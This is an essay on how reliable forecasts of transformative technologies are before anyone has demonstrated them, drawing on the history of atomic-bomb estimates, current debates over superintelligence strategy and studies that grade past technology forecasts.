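# Expectations about transformative technologies nobody has yet seen: how credible they are and how states and companies use them

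## What it means to expect a technology nobody has seen

Governments and companies sometimes have to decide what to do about a technology before anyone has shown that it works. They faced this with the atomic bomb from 1939, when physicists in several countries came to think it possible, until July 1945, when the United States set one off in the Trinity test. They face it now with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A demonstration is an event, observed publicly or privately, that shows the technology working. Until there is one, people base decisions to fund research or threaten rivals on calculation and expert opinion.

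A government could not wait to see an atomic bomb demonstrated before deciding whether to pay for one. The MAUD Committee (1941), a panel of scientists advising the British government on uranium, warned that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale. Uranium-235, the rare form of the metal that a bomb needs, is quite stable below a certain critical mass and explodes above it, so nobody could build a miniature bomb. Proof therefore required building a plant to separate the uranium-235, and that plant made up most of the cost.

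A country that might be attacked with an atomic bomb had even less reason to wait. In 1940 Frisch and Peierls, two physicists at Birmingham University, considered in *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* what Britain could do if Germany had such a bomb. They could think of no shelter that would protect people on a large scale. The best reply they saw was to threaten Germany with a similar bomb, so Britain would have to start production immediately, whether or not a German bomb existed.

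### Four kinds of claim

The sentence "Our rival will have superintelligence within five years and will dominate us with it" combines four claims. A feasibility claim is that people can build the technology at all. A timing claim is about when it will arrive and what it will cost. An effect claim is about what it will do once it exists, including what power it will give its owner. A possession claim is about who has it or who will have it first. The evidence can be excellent for one of these claims and almost nonexistent for another.

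Vannevar Bush, the engineer in charge of American wartime research, was in this situation in the autumn of 1941. He had the British findings, and in November he received a second opinion from a committee of the National Academy of Sciences (1941). The committee considered the probability of success, the destructive effect, the time and the cost as separate questions, but did not include German progress among them.

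A forecaster can be nearly sure that a technology is possible while being very unsure of a quantity involved. Bush had good physics to support the feasibility of a bomb. The Academy's committee judged a powerful explosion "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be", provided someone brought enough uranium-235 together quickly. It could only put the amount needed between 2 and 100 kilograms, a fiftyfold range, because nobody yet had enough of the separated material to make the necessary measurements. But a bomb of either size would work, and the committee did not regard the question as a major one.

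Bush's sense of the timing depended on engineers' judgments about plants that nobody had built. The MAUD Committee passed on an estimate from the British chemical company ICI that material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943 if no major unforeseen difficulty arose, which was a large proviso for a new industry. The Americans expected bombs in three or four years, and only if the country put all possible effort into the program. The date therefore depended partly on what Bush's own government decided to do, so he could not treat the forecast as fixed and plan around it.

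The claim about the bomb's effect was partly physical and partly political. The MAUD Committee estimated that the explosion would be equivalent to 1,800 tons of TNT. According to the Churchill Archives Centre's *The blast from an Atomic Bomb*, its damage estimate came from calculations by the physicist G. I. Taylor. The American committee, which had not seen Taylor's calculations, reckoned that such a fast explosion would waste much of its energy as heat and do only about a tenth of the damage of TNT releasing the same energy. There were no experimental data that might have settled the matter. The MAUD Committee also concluded that the bomb was "likely to lead to decisive results in the war". This was a political claim about how an enemy government would behave after an attack, and neutron measurements could not test it.

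Bush had almost no evidence about Germany. The MAUD Committee knew that the Germans had gone to a lot of trouble to obtain heavy water, which is useful in some atomic work, but it thought heavy water was unlikely to be of immediate value for war. Beyond this, it could only observe that its own line of work would occur to any capable physicist. This made a German bomb program plausible but gave little reason to think Germany was ahead. After Germany's defeat, Churchill described the German effort as considerable but far behind.

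Five months after Bush first briefed President Roosevelt, new results had changed some of these claims. Bush (1942) told the president in *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* that the explosive would apparently be more powerful than previously thought, and that production looked more certain. The schedule had not changed. Bush had no indication of the enemy program's status and had taken no definite steps to find out.

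When all four claims are made together, people can easily extend their confidence in the best-supported one to the rest. Suppose a minister is 90 percent sure that a certain weapon is possible. If it is possible, the minister gives it a 50 percent chance of arriving within five years; if it arrives by then, a 50 percent chance of being decisive; and if all of that happens, a 30 percent chance that the rival gets it first. The probability of the whole story is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 7 percent. The minister may still want to act on a 7 percent chance, but should not mistake it for 90 percent.

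### Two meanings of "credible"

Writers on this subject use "credible" in different senses for forecasts and threats. A forecast is credible if the support for it is good enough to act on. A threat or promise is credible if people believe it because the speaker could carry it out and would benefit from doing so.

A company's forecast that its product is two years away is therefore less credible if the company profits when investors believe it, whereas a state's threat is more credible if the state would gain by carrying it out. A threat to use a weapon that nobody has seen has to be credible both as a forecast that the weapon can be built and as a statement that the state will use it. Had Britain announced in 1942 that it would answer a German atomic bomb with one of its own, German leaders would have had to judge whether British physicists could build the bomb and whether a British government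 would drop it.

How much support is "enough to act on" depends on the action. Suppose a precaution costs C and would avert a loss L if the technology arrives, which has probability p. On the simplest calculation, the precaution is worth taking when p is greater than C/L. If the loss would be a thousand times the cost, any probability above one in a thousand is enough. A doubtful forecast can therefore be a reasonable basis for policy.

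People in 1941 reasoned informally in roughly this way. In May of that year the National Academy of Sciences committee admitted that six more months of work might show that a vigorous effort was not justified. It recommended the six months anyway, because the country "must not risk" letting an enemy put fission to military use first. It also thought that most of the physicists concerned were not suited to important posts in other defense projects, so the work would take less away from those projects than it seemed. James Conant, a senior science adviser who worked with Bush, had wanted to shelve uranium research until the war was over. In September, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Moving Forward* (2014), Conant heard the plans for a definite weapon and said, "we must do it first. We can't afford not to". Churchill was less enthusiastic. In a minute of August 1941, he wrote that he was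 "quite content with the existing explosives" but did not want to stand in the way of improvement. *Statement by Prime Minister Attlee and Former Prime Minister Churchill* (Attlee and Churchill, 1945) made the minute public on the day of the Hiroshima announcement.

The same rule explains why Roosevelt at first approved so little. The Academy's November report estimated that the separation plant would cost $50 million to $100 million, and the research needed beforehand "some millions". Bush had stressed the uncertainty at the briefing on October 9, and the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* records that Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible on research and development but not to go on to production without asking again. The forecast was credible enough to justify research but not yet production. It would have had to be far more credible to justify a bombing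 attack. In 1945 Churchill still called the later decision to build on a huge scale a "heart-shaking risk", although it rested on much more evidence.

This arithmetic has two problems. It encourages exaggeration, because a large enough L can justify nearly anything, and L comes from the effect claim, which is often among the least tested of the four. It also treats the precaution as harmless apart from its price. If two states each start a crash program in case the other has one, each gives the other more reason to be afraid, and the sum above leaves that out.

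### Terms for AI and for strategy

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, use a slightly higher standard, comparing AI with the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds AGI under either definition. Both terms describe how well a machine performs tasks.

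A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls a very similar condition a "strategic monopoly" and distinguishes it from a lesser dominance that would let a state subdue its adversaries in many ways but leave their nuclear deterrents intact. To gain a monopoly, a state would have to defeat those deterrents, perhaps by using AI to find every hidden submarine and mobile missile launcher, or by building a missile defense that stops every incoming missile.

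"Whoever builds superintelligence will dominate the world" is a disputed claim about the technology's effects, not part of its definition. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence, and other writers who expect spies to wipe out any lead before long. They also report the contrary view that superintelligence would be so far beyond us that we can no more guess what it could do to a nuclear arsenal than gorillas can guess how humans might defeat them. If that is right, it weakens confident predictions that nuclear forces would be safe about as much as confident predictions that they would not.

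Deterrence by denial discourages an action by making it look futile, while deterrence by punishment threatens harm in return. Frisch and Peierls considered both, though they used neither term. They saw no way to provide shelters good enough to make a German attack pointless, which would have been denial, so they were left with punishment, the threat of retaliating with a British bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to deter one another from even trying to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

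A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, so the attacker relies on a forecast, whereas an attack to forestall an imminent strike responds to forces that already exist and are about to move. Rendall and colleagues doubt that superintelligence would provoke a preventive attack at present, partly because policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. They add that the same complacency could lead states to underestimate the danger of losing control of the technology.

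### What AI has and has not shown by December 2026

Some forecasts about AI have come true. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

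Nobody has observed superintelligence. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues called it "only a theoretical possibility". The Riemann proof came out the following month but did not change that, because the definition requires nearly all cognitive tasks, not only the hardest ones in mathematics. AI has not made any state dominant over the others either. It is less clear whether AGI exists. Some researchers maintain that it has already arrived, and since they are looking at the same systems as everyone else, much of the disagreement must be over what should count as AGI.

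These achievements support some claims about superintelligence more than others. They are evidence that it is feasible, because they show machines doing intellectual work at a level that few or no humans reach. They also bear on timing, though less directly. Rendall and colleagues think the role of coding agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of AI speeding up its own development. The achievements reveal very little about whether an AI could disarm a nuclear power. A published proof or a released product shows what its maker has, but not what a rival may be holding back.

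Forecasters of AI have one advantage over the physicists of 1941. A lump of uranium-235 below the critical mass cannot sustain a chain reaction, but AI systems well short of superintelligence can already do a great deal, and researchers can test each one. This also means there may never be a single test of superintelligence, like the Trinity test of the atomic bomb in 1945, that makes doubters and believers agree.

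## How physicists judged the atomic bomb before it was tested

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, Britain's leading nuclear physicist, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Rutherford was right about the reactions known at the time. Experimenters fired charged particles at nuclei, nearly all of them missed, and the few hits released much less energy than the apparatus consumed. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a newspaper report of the speech and thought that neutrons could get around the problem, because they have no electric charge and nuclei do not repel them. If an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each could trigger a reaction in another nucleus, and the process would sustain itself.

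Szilard could not name such an element, but he kept the idea secret because of its possible military uses. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) credits only one other person, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau, with thinking of a neutron chain reaction before 1939.

The element turned out to be uranium. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded it with neutrons in Berlin and found barium, which is little more than half as heavy. Within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process they named fission. They calculated that each split released about 200 million electron volts, whereas an atom in a chemical explosion releases a few electron volts at most. Enrico Fermi's team in Rome had been splitting uranium since 1934 but thought it was making heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested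 the right explanation in 1934, but she offered no proof and had little influence.

Once physicists knew about fission, the chain reaction was easy to think of. Ord reports that Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California all thought of it within about a week. Whether it would happen depended on the average number of neutrons a splitting nucleus releases, which a small laboratory could measure. In April 1939 Joliot-Curie's team published a count high enough for a chain reaction.

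A bomb still seemed implausible because more than 99 percent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons of moderate speed without splitting. Slow neutrons do split the rare uranium-235, so an engineer might slow the neutrons on purpose, but Frisch and Peierls explained why this would make a poor bomb. A slowed neutron takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to reach its next nucleus, and in that time the hot uranium expands enough to let the neutrons escape. The explosion would be no more powerful than one from ordinary explosives. Physicists who dismissed the bomb in 1939 were mostly thinking of natural uranium, and they were right about that material.

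### Critical mass

Early in 1940 Frisch and Peierls asked what would happen in nearly pure uranium-235 if the neutrons were not slowed down. A neutron released inside a lump either splits another nucleus or escapes through the surface. A sphere with twice the radius has eight times the volume but only four times the surface, so a smaller share of its neutrons escapes. The critical mass is the amount at which new neutrons exactly replace the lost ones. In a larger mass, the number of neutrons grows exponentially.

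A chain reaction in uranium-235 grows very fast. A kilogram contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ atoms. If every fission causes two more, then after 80 doublings, 2⁸⁰ (about 1.2 × 10²⁴) nuclei are splitting at once. With the earlier generations, the total is about 2.4 × 10²⁴, nearly the whole kilogram. Frisch and Peierls estimated that each generation takes 2.6 billionths of a second, so 80 of them would take about a fifth of a microsecond, though the true time is closer to a microsecond.

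Each fission releases 200 million electron volts, so a kilogram that fissions completely releases about 8 × 10¹³ joules, equivalent to nearly 20 kilotons of TNT. Roughly an eighth of this energy escapes or is released later as radioactivity, which leaves about 17 kilotons for the explosion.

No real bomb gets that much out of its uranium, because the last ten doublings supply 99.9 percent of the energy, and by then the metal is already flying apart. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's public account of 1945, Smyth blamed the shortness of this interval for almost all the project's technical difficulties.

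Frisch and Peierls calculated a critical mass of 600 grams, about the size of a golf ball. They called this figure the only uncertainty in their conclusions and said experimenters could settle it once they had separated a little uranium-235. In *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, the Los Alamos physicist Mark Chadwick (2021) gives the correct figure as 46 kilograms, about 75 times their estimate.

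The mistake was in one input. Physicists express the chance that a neutron will split a nucleus as a target area, the fission cross-section, which they measure in barns (10⁻²⁴ square centimeters). Frisch and Peierls assumed 10 barns, and the best modern value is about 1.2. A formula that the Los Alamos laboratory used from 1943 shows why this mattered so much:

r = (π/√3) × f ÷ (n√[(ν − 1)σ_F σ_T])

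Here r is the critical radius, n the number of atoms per cubic centimeter, ν the number of neutrons per fission, σ_F the fission cross-section, and σ_T the cross-section for all collisions that deflect a neutron. The correction factor f shortens the radius by about a quarter. If both cross-sections are twice as large as the physicist thinks, the true radius is half the estimate and the true critical mass is an eighth. The formula itself is good, since with modern inputs Mark Chadwick gets 55 kilograms from it, about 20 percent above the result of a full computer simulation.

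James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron and a member of the MAUD Committee, soon saw that 10 barns was too high for the fission cross-section of uranium-235. Merle Tuve in Washington had measured fission in natural uranium using neutrons with too little energy to split uranium-238, so all the fission must have come from uranium-235. Corrected for the rarity of uranium-235, his measurement implied a cross-section of about 0.4 barns. Chadwick suspected that this was too low, because the nucleus has a geometrical area of about 1.7 barns, and Bohr expected the cross-section to be no larger than that. The true value lies between 0.4 and 1.7 barns. Chadwick could set these bounds without any pure uranium-235, and he and Frisch then began measurements at Liverpool to narrow them.

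By the summer of 1941, the MAUD Committee's best estimate of the critical mass was 9 kilograms and its pessimistic estimate was 43. The pessimistic estimate was almost exactly right, partly by luck. Mark Chadwick shows that the committee's fission cross-section was too high and its other cross-section too low, and the errors nearly canceled. American estimates kept changing for two more years. Oppenheimer and Gregory Breit calculated 5 kilograms in February 1942, and Oppenheimer reported 60 at Los Alamos in April 1943.

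Frisch and Peierls's underestimate of the critical mass may have helped the project get started. They imagined a plant of about 100,000 separating tubes producing 100 grams of uranium-235 a day, enough for a one-kilogram bomb every ten days. With the true critical mass, the same plant would have needed 460 days to make one bomb. Had they known this, it would have been harder to tell the government that the cost was "certainly not prohibitive".

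### Estimates and outcomes

The table compares the early estimates with what happened. Most of the outcomes come from Ord, and the critical mass from Mark Chadwick.

| Quantity | Estimate | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical mass | Francis Perrin, May 1939: 44 tons | 46 kg | About 900 times too high, but for a different material |
| Critical mass | Frisch and Peierls, 1940: 0.6 kg, or "a pound or two" | 46 kg | About 75 times too low |
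| Uranium-235 in a bomb | MAUD Committee, 1941: 10–11 kg | About 51 kg at Hiroshima | About 5 times too low |
| Energy released | Frisch and Peierls, 1940: 10 kilotons | 13 kilotons at Hiroshima, 21 at Nagasaki | Within about a factor of two |
| Energy released | MAUD Committee, 1941: 3.6 kilotons | 13 kilotons at Hiroshima | About 4 times too low |
| Cost of separation plant | MAUD Committee, 1941: $20 million | At least $870 million | More than 40 times too low |
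| Operating cost per bomb | MAUD Committee, 1941: $1.4 million | About $97 million | About 70 times too low |
| Date of first bomb | MAUD Committee, July 1941: material by end of 1943 | July 1945 | About a year and a half too early |
| Date of first bombs | National Academy of Sciences, November 1941: three or four years | July 1945 | Correct |

Ord lists Perrin's 44 tons as an estimate for uranium-235, but Perrin was calculating for ordinary uranium. Most of the drop from Perrin's figure to Frisch and Peierls's therefore came from the switch to uranium-235 rather than from better physics.

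Ord's figure of 3.6 kilotons is for the bomb's energy. It is twice the figure given by the MAUD Committee, which wrote that 25 pounds of uranium would have the "destructive effect" of 1,800 tons of TNT. The two figures are consistent, because the Churchill Archives Centre records that G. I. Taylor expected a uranium bomb to be 50 to 75 percent less efficient at producing blast than ordinary explosive.

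The cost figures change more. Ord takes MAUD's $20 million plant to be capable of ten bombs a year, but the MAUD Committee wrote that it would produce a kilogram a day, or three bombs a month, which is 36 a year. Ord's $1.4 million a bomb implies running costs of $14 million a year, or about $390,000 a bomb if the plant makes 36. The true cost was about 250 times that. Much of this larger error arises because the Hiroshima bomb contained far more uranium than the committee had planned for.

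Comparing costs per kilogram of uranium-235 instead of per bomb avoids that complication. At the end of the war the American plants were producing enough uranium-235 for one Hiroshima-type bomb every two months, or roughly 0.8 kilograms a day, which is close to the output the committee had in mind. The committee's estimates of construction and operating costs per kilogram were both too low by a factor of about 50.

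The physicists thus estimated the bomb's effects far better than its costs. Their estimates of the energy released per kilogram were the most accurate. The National Academy of Sciences expected the equivalent of about 300 tons of TNT per kilogram and MAUD's figures imply nearly the same, while the Hiroshima bomb released about 250.

Frisch and Peierls's estimate of 10 kilotons is less impressive than it looks, because they calculated it for a 4.7-kilogram sphere, which is far below the true critical mass and would not have exploded. They did get the formula right. Lestone and Rosen (2021), in *Comparison between historic nuclear explosion yield formulas*, found that three later wartime groups, apparently working independently, derived the same dependence on mass, radius and reaction speed, with formulas that differ mainly in a numerical factor. Lestone and Rosen also warn that many copies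 of the memorandum misprint the yield a hundred times too high. The misprint can be recognized from the memorandum's other figures. Frisch and Peierls expected the bomb to release about a tenth of the available energy, which for 4.7 kilograms at 17 kilotons per kilogram is about 8 kilotons.

A bomb's yield follows from a few constants that are the same in every laboratory, and the MAUD Committee had a precedent for its damage in the 1917 explosion of a ship at Halifax, Nova Scotia. The ship was carrying some 2,300 tons of explosives, and the blast destroyed almost everything within three-quarters of a mile. But nobody had ever run a factory for separating uranium. The committee had done nearly all it could in the laboratory, and judged that the process "does not appear unduly difficult as a piece of chemical engineering". The Americans admitted that they had no data for a better cost estimate,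 and their range of $50 million to $100 million was 9 to 17 times too low.

Part of the overrun came from building several kinds of separation plant at once, which the Americans did to save time in case some failed. MAUD had costed only gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through fine barriers. But Ord's percentages imply that building the gaseous diffusion plant alone cost over $400 million, about twenty times MAUD's figure. Better engineering could have lowered the cost a great deal. After the war, small teams got centrifuges to separate uranium about 50 times more efficiently, using fairly minor innovations that Ord thinks were within reach during the war.

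Bohr made the opposite mistake in 1939, when he said that nobody could make a bomb "unless you turn the United States into one huge factory". When he later saw the scale of the American project, he joked that he had been right. Ord calculates that at its peak the project took 0.4 percent of American GDP and 0.2 percent of the workforce. This was a very large amount for one weapon, but a rich country could afford it.

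Errors in estimating cost matter as much to a decision as errors in physics, because the chance of success needed to justify a project rises in proportion to its cost. If a 1 percent chance of success is enough to justify a $20 million plant, the same plant at $870 million would need a chance of more than 40 percent.

### Why officials were slow to believe it

Scientists advising governments had good reasons for doubt at first. In the spring of 1939 Henry Tizard, a senior adviser on British air defense, put the odds against a bomb at 100,000 to 1. George Thomson, who later chaired the MAUD Committee, tried to start a chain reaction in natural uranium, failed, and had concluded by February 1940 that the work was not worth pursuing. Frisch and Peierls's memorandum shifted attention from natural uranium to separated uranium-235. Even then the MAUD Committee began "with more skepticism than belief",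 and its members needed fifteen months of research to be persuaded.

American officials were slower, and had less excuse because Szilard and Albert Einstein had warned Roosevelt in August 1939. Roosevelt set up a uranium committee under Lyman Briggs, a government physicist. Ord describes it as badly run and short of resources. Its members were interested mainly in nuclear power. For two years the American program did not consider a fast-neutron bomb and kept working on slow neutrons, with which a bomb really would fizzle.

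The British sent Briggs their findings, including the MAUD report, and heard almost nothing back. In late August 1941 Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British program, flew to the United States to find out why. He discovered that Briggs had put the papers in a safe without showing them to the committee.

Oliphant took the British results directly to Ernest Lawrence, a Nobel laureate at Berkeley, who began pressing the case in Washington. That autumn, James Chadwick told two American scientists visiting Britain that there was a 99 percent chance of an explosive reaction with pure uranium-235. According to the Department of Energy's Office of Scientific and Technical Information, Bush sought the National Academy's second opinion partly to verify the British results.

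The check was useful but less independent than it may have seemed to Bush. Although the American committee made its own calculations, it relied on a secret British paper for the efficiency of the explosion. The critical mass remained unsettled, but the National Academy of Sciences thought that perhaps a hundredth of a gram of uranium-235 would be enough to decide between a fission cross-section near 3 barns and one near 0.5. A government could therefore narrow the range of possible critical masses with a very small experiment before committing to an enormous factory.

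American spending shows how much it mattered whether officials believed in the bomb. According to Ord, the United States spent $15 million on the program in its first three years and $1.8 billion in its last three.

### The German program

On April 29, 1939, German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and a project at the war office followed immediately. Ord thinks that the Germans, like the Americans at first, never considered a fast-neutron bomb, but the evidence is mixed. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) cites an anonymous report to German Army Ordnance from the spring of 1942 that put the critical mass between 10 and 100 kilograms. The American estimate a few months earlier was 2 to 100 kilograms, so someone in Germany had roughly the right answer at about the same time.

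Werner Heisenberg, the German program's best-known physicist, gave figures at different times from ten kilograms to several tons for the uranium a bomb would need. He reportedly once said a bomb would be about the size of a pineapple, which is not far off for the uranium alone. Yet when he heard about Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, as a prisoner in England, he did not believe it was a true nuclear bomb, because he could not imagine the Americans obtaining two tons of uranium-235. By August 14, knowing that a uranium bomb had worked, he was lecturing his fellow prisoners on a correct theory of it.

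Hans Bethe, the physicist who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, inferred from Heisenberg's figure of two tons that Heisenberg could not have been working on a weapon. This is plausible, since anyone planning a bomb would have needed to settle the figure. British and American physicists also started with very different numbers, but their governments kept paying them to find out which was right. Germany gave its project moderate support in 1939 and never came close to matching the American commitment.

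### Trinity, the atmosphere and Castle Bravo

By 1945 Los Alamos understood the uranium bomb well enough that the United States used it at Hiroshima without testing the design. The design was simple, a gun that fired one piece of uranium into another, and since late 1944 the laboratory had been receiving enough enriched uranium to check its calculations directly. The plutonium bomb instead relied on explosives squeezing a ball of metal evenly from all sides, and Los Alamos carried out the Trinity test to find out whether this worked.

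Before the Trinity test, physicists who were sure that a nuclear explosion was possible could still disagree more than a hundredfold about the yield of this particular device. In a betting pool on the yield, Norman Ramsey took zero, Oppenheimer 300 tons of TNT, George Kistiakowsky 1,400 tons, Bethe 8 kilotons and Edward Teller 45 kilotons. Isidor Rabi arrived late, took 18 kilotons and won, because the yield was about 21.

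In 1942 Teller asked whether a fission bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and the physicists had to be much surer about this question. The bomb would heat the air around it to many millions of degrees, which might make the nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If that fusion released enough heat to ignite the air beyond, the reaction could spread until the whole atmosphere had burned. An experiment could not test this safely.

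Bethe calculated that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, because hot air radiates energy away faster than fusing nitrogen can supply it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up a fuller version of the calculation in 1946, after the United States had already exploded five atomic bombs. They assumed that nitrogen reacts about as readily as it conceivably could, and found that the losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. This kind of argument is safer than a prediction of yield, because its assumptions can be badly wrong in one direction without changing the answer. But they acknowledged that their reasoning was complicated and lacked a good experimental basis, and they wanted more work done.

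An argument of this type can still fail if everyone has left out a reaction, as American weapon designers did eight years later. On March 1, 1954, in the Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll, they exploded a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield about 6 megatons, and it yielded 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium, which fuses readily, and treated the more plentiful lithium-7 as almost inert. But a fast enough neutron breaks lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron. The extra tritium fused, and the extra neutrons split more of the bomb's uranium.

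Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. The designers had already seen a hydrogen device work in the Ivy Mike test of 1952, but that test used liquid deuterium as fuel, so it gave them no data on how lithium would behave.

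## How accurate past technology forecasts were

The atomic bomb is only one case, and people remember the forecasts of 1940 and 1941 partly because the bomb worked. To measure the accuracy of technology forecasts more generally, researchers take a list of old predictions whose dates have passed and grade every item. Graders have given the same forecaster scores from 7 percent to 86 percent, so a score means little without the grading rules.

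### Three large collections

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had turned to forecasting, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed one hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright had eight people with scientific backgrounds grade the list independently on a five-point scale. He counted an item as accurate if its average grade was at least "Okay", the second-highest grade, and about 45 percent passed. The panel gave some of its best grades to the business use of computers and satellite broadcasts received at home, and some of its worst to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap, reasonably effective missile defense.

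Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, says it is hard to tell whether 45 percent is a good result, because nobody in 1967 asked other experts about the same hundred items. He could still compare the result with Kahn and Wiener's own confidence. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for a "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these estimates. This might mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the items to come true, or only that they thought most of the items had a good chance.

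Muehlhauser favors the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one mean a probability of 83 percent, so they must have thought the items on the main list were more likely than that. If so, they were badly overconfident. Untrained people who say they are 90 percent sure of their answers to fairly hard general-knowledge questions are usually right 70 to 80 percent of the time.

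In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) collected 761 forecasts about technology, population, energy and the economy from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. All were made for at least ten years ahead, and Mullins could check 435 of them. A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Of the 435 forecasts, 152 succeeded, or 35 percent. The success rate was 37 percent for technology forecasts and 38 percent for a sample of 32 forecasts from Kahn and Wiener's book.

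Forecasts that extrapolated numerical trends succeeded 48 percent of the time, and forecasts by expert panels succeeded 16 percent of the time. Mullins estimated that random guesses would succeed 21 percent of the time. These results do not support Mullins's conclusion that every method did better than guessing. Mullins tested only whether each method did significantly worse than guessing, and a method can pass that test without being any better. Nearly all the panel forecasts came from one 1964 RAND Corporation study, so their low success rate is weak evidence against experts in general.

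Many of the failed forecasts were right about the event but wrong about the date. Mullins's tables imply that about 250 of the 435 events had happened by 2018, nearly 100 of them outside the permitted window. Mullins found that forecasters were as likely to name a date too early as too late. But that comparison leaves out forecasts of events that had not happened, which may include the most overoptimistic ones.

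The third collection of forecasts scored much better. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gathered 81 statements about the equipment of land warfare in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average grade was 0.76.

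Kott and Perconti's rule was easier to satisfy than Mullins's. They gave a statement full marks if, by 2020, anyone in the world had a tested prototype, had sold the system or had used it even experimentally. Their score therefore mostly measures whether the weapons were feasible by a generous deadline, not whether they changed how anyone fights. The score also depends on the definition of success. It is 81 percent if half-true statements count, 73 percent if they do not, and 89 percent if a statement only has to point to a promising line of research.

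Forecasts about information technology scored higher on average (0.87) than forecasts about physical equipment (0.65). Sensors scored 0.95, while weapons that fire at visible targets scored 0.50. Part of this gap comes from disagreement among the forecasters. One predicted that neither ground vehicles nor aircraft would have laser weapons by 2020, while others predicted an aircraft with a laser that could destroy other aircraft. Because these predictions conflict, together they score about half almost regardless of what happens.

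Still, Albright had found a similar gap in Kahn and Wiener's list, where about 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than 50 percent of the rest. Albright attributes the gap to trends that forecasters could extend, since computing and communication were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967. This would also explain why trend extrapolation did best in Mullins's sample.

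Researchers disagree about whether accuracy falls as forecasters look further ahead. Fye and colleagues (2013), using the same 30 percent rule as Mullins, found that 38 or 39 percent of technology forecasts succeeded over periods of up to ten years and only 14 percent over longer ones. Mullins, who worked at the company that did this earlier analysis, found no decline in accuracy between ten years and more than twenty. The choice of documents seems to affect the measured success rate at least as much as how far ahead the forecasts look.

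### Kurzweil's 86 percent

The inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions are the best test of how much a forecaster's score depends on the grader, because several people have graded them. In his late-1990s book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he predicted what technology would be like in 2009, 2019 and later years. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong, which puts 86 percent in the first two groups. In 2017 he told Fortune that 86 percent had been correct, and 78 percent "exactly to the year".

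Other graders judged Kurzweil's predictions less accurate. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, recruited volunteers to grade the predictions for 2009 from "true" to "false", and a separate group did the same. He repeated the exercise in 2020 with the predictions for 2019. In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia, taking the wording literally.

| Grader | Predictions | Share judged right |
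|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147, for 2009 | 86% correct or "essentially correct" |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172, for 2009 | 42% true or weakly true |
| Second volunteer group | 172, for 2009 | 30% true or weakly true |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 105, for 2019 | 24% true or weakly true |
| Luu | 59, for various dates up to 2019 | 7% |

These graders did not all grade the same predictions, and those for 2019 seem to have turned out worse than those for 2009. According to Slashdot's account of the 2020 results, 52 percent of the volunteers' grades were a plain "false". But Armstrong's volunteers and Kurzweil himself graded the same predictions for 2009, and their scores still differ by 44 percentage points.

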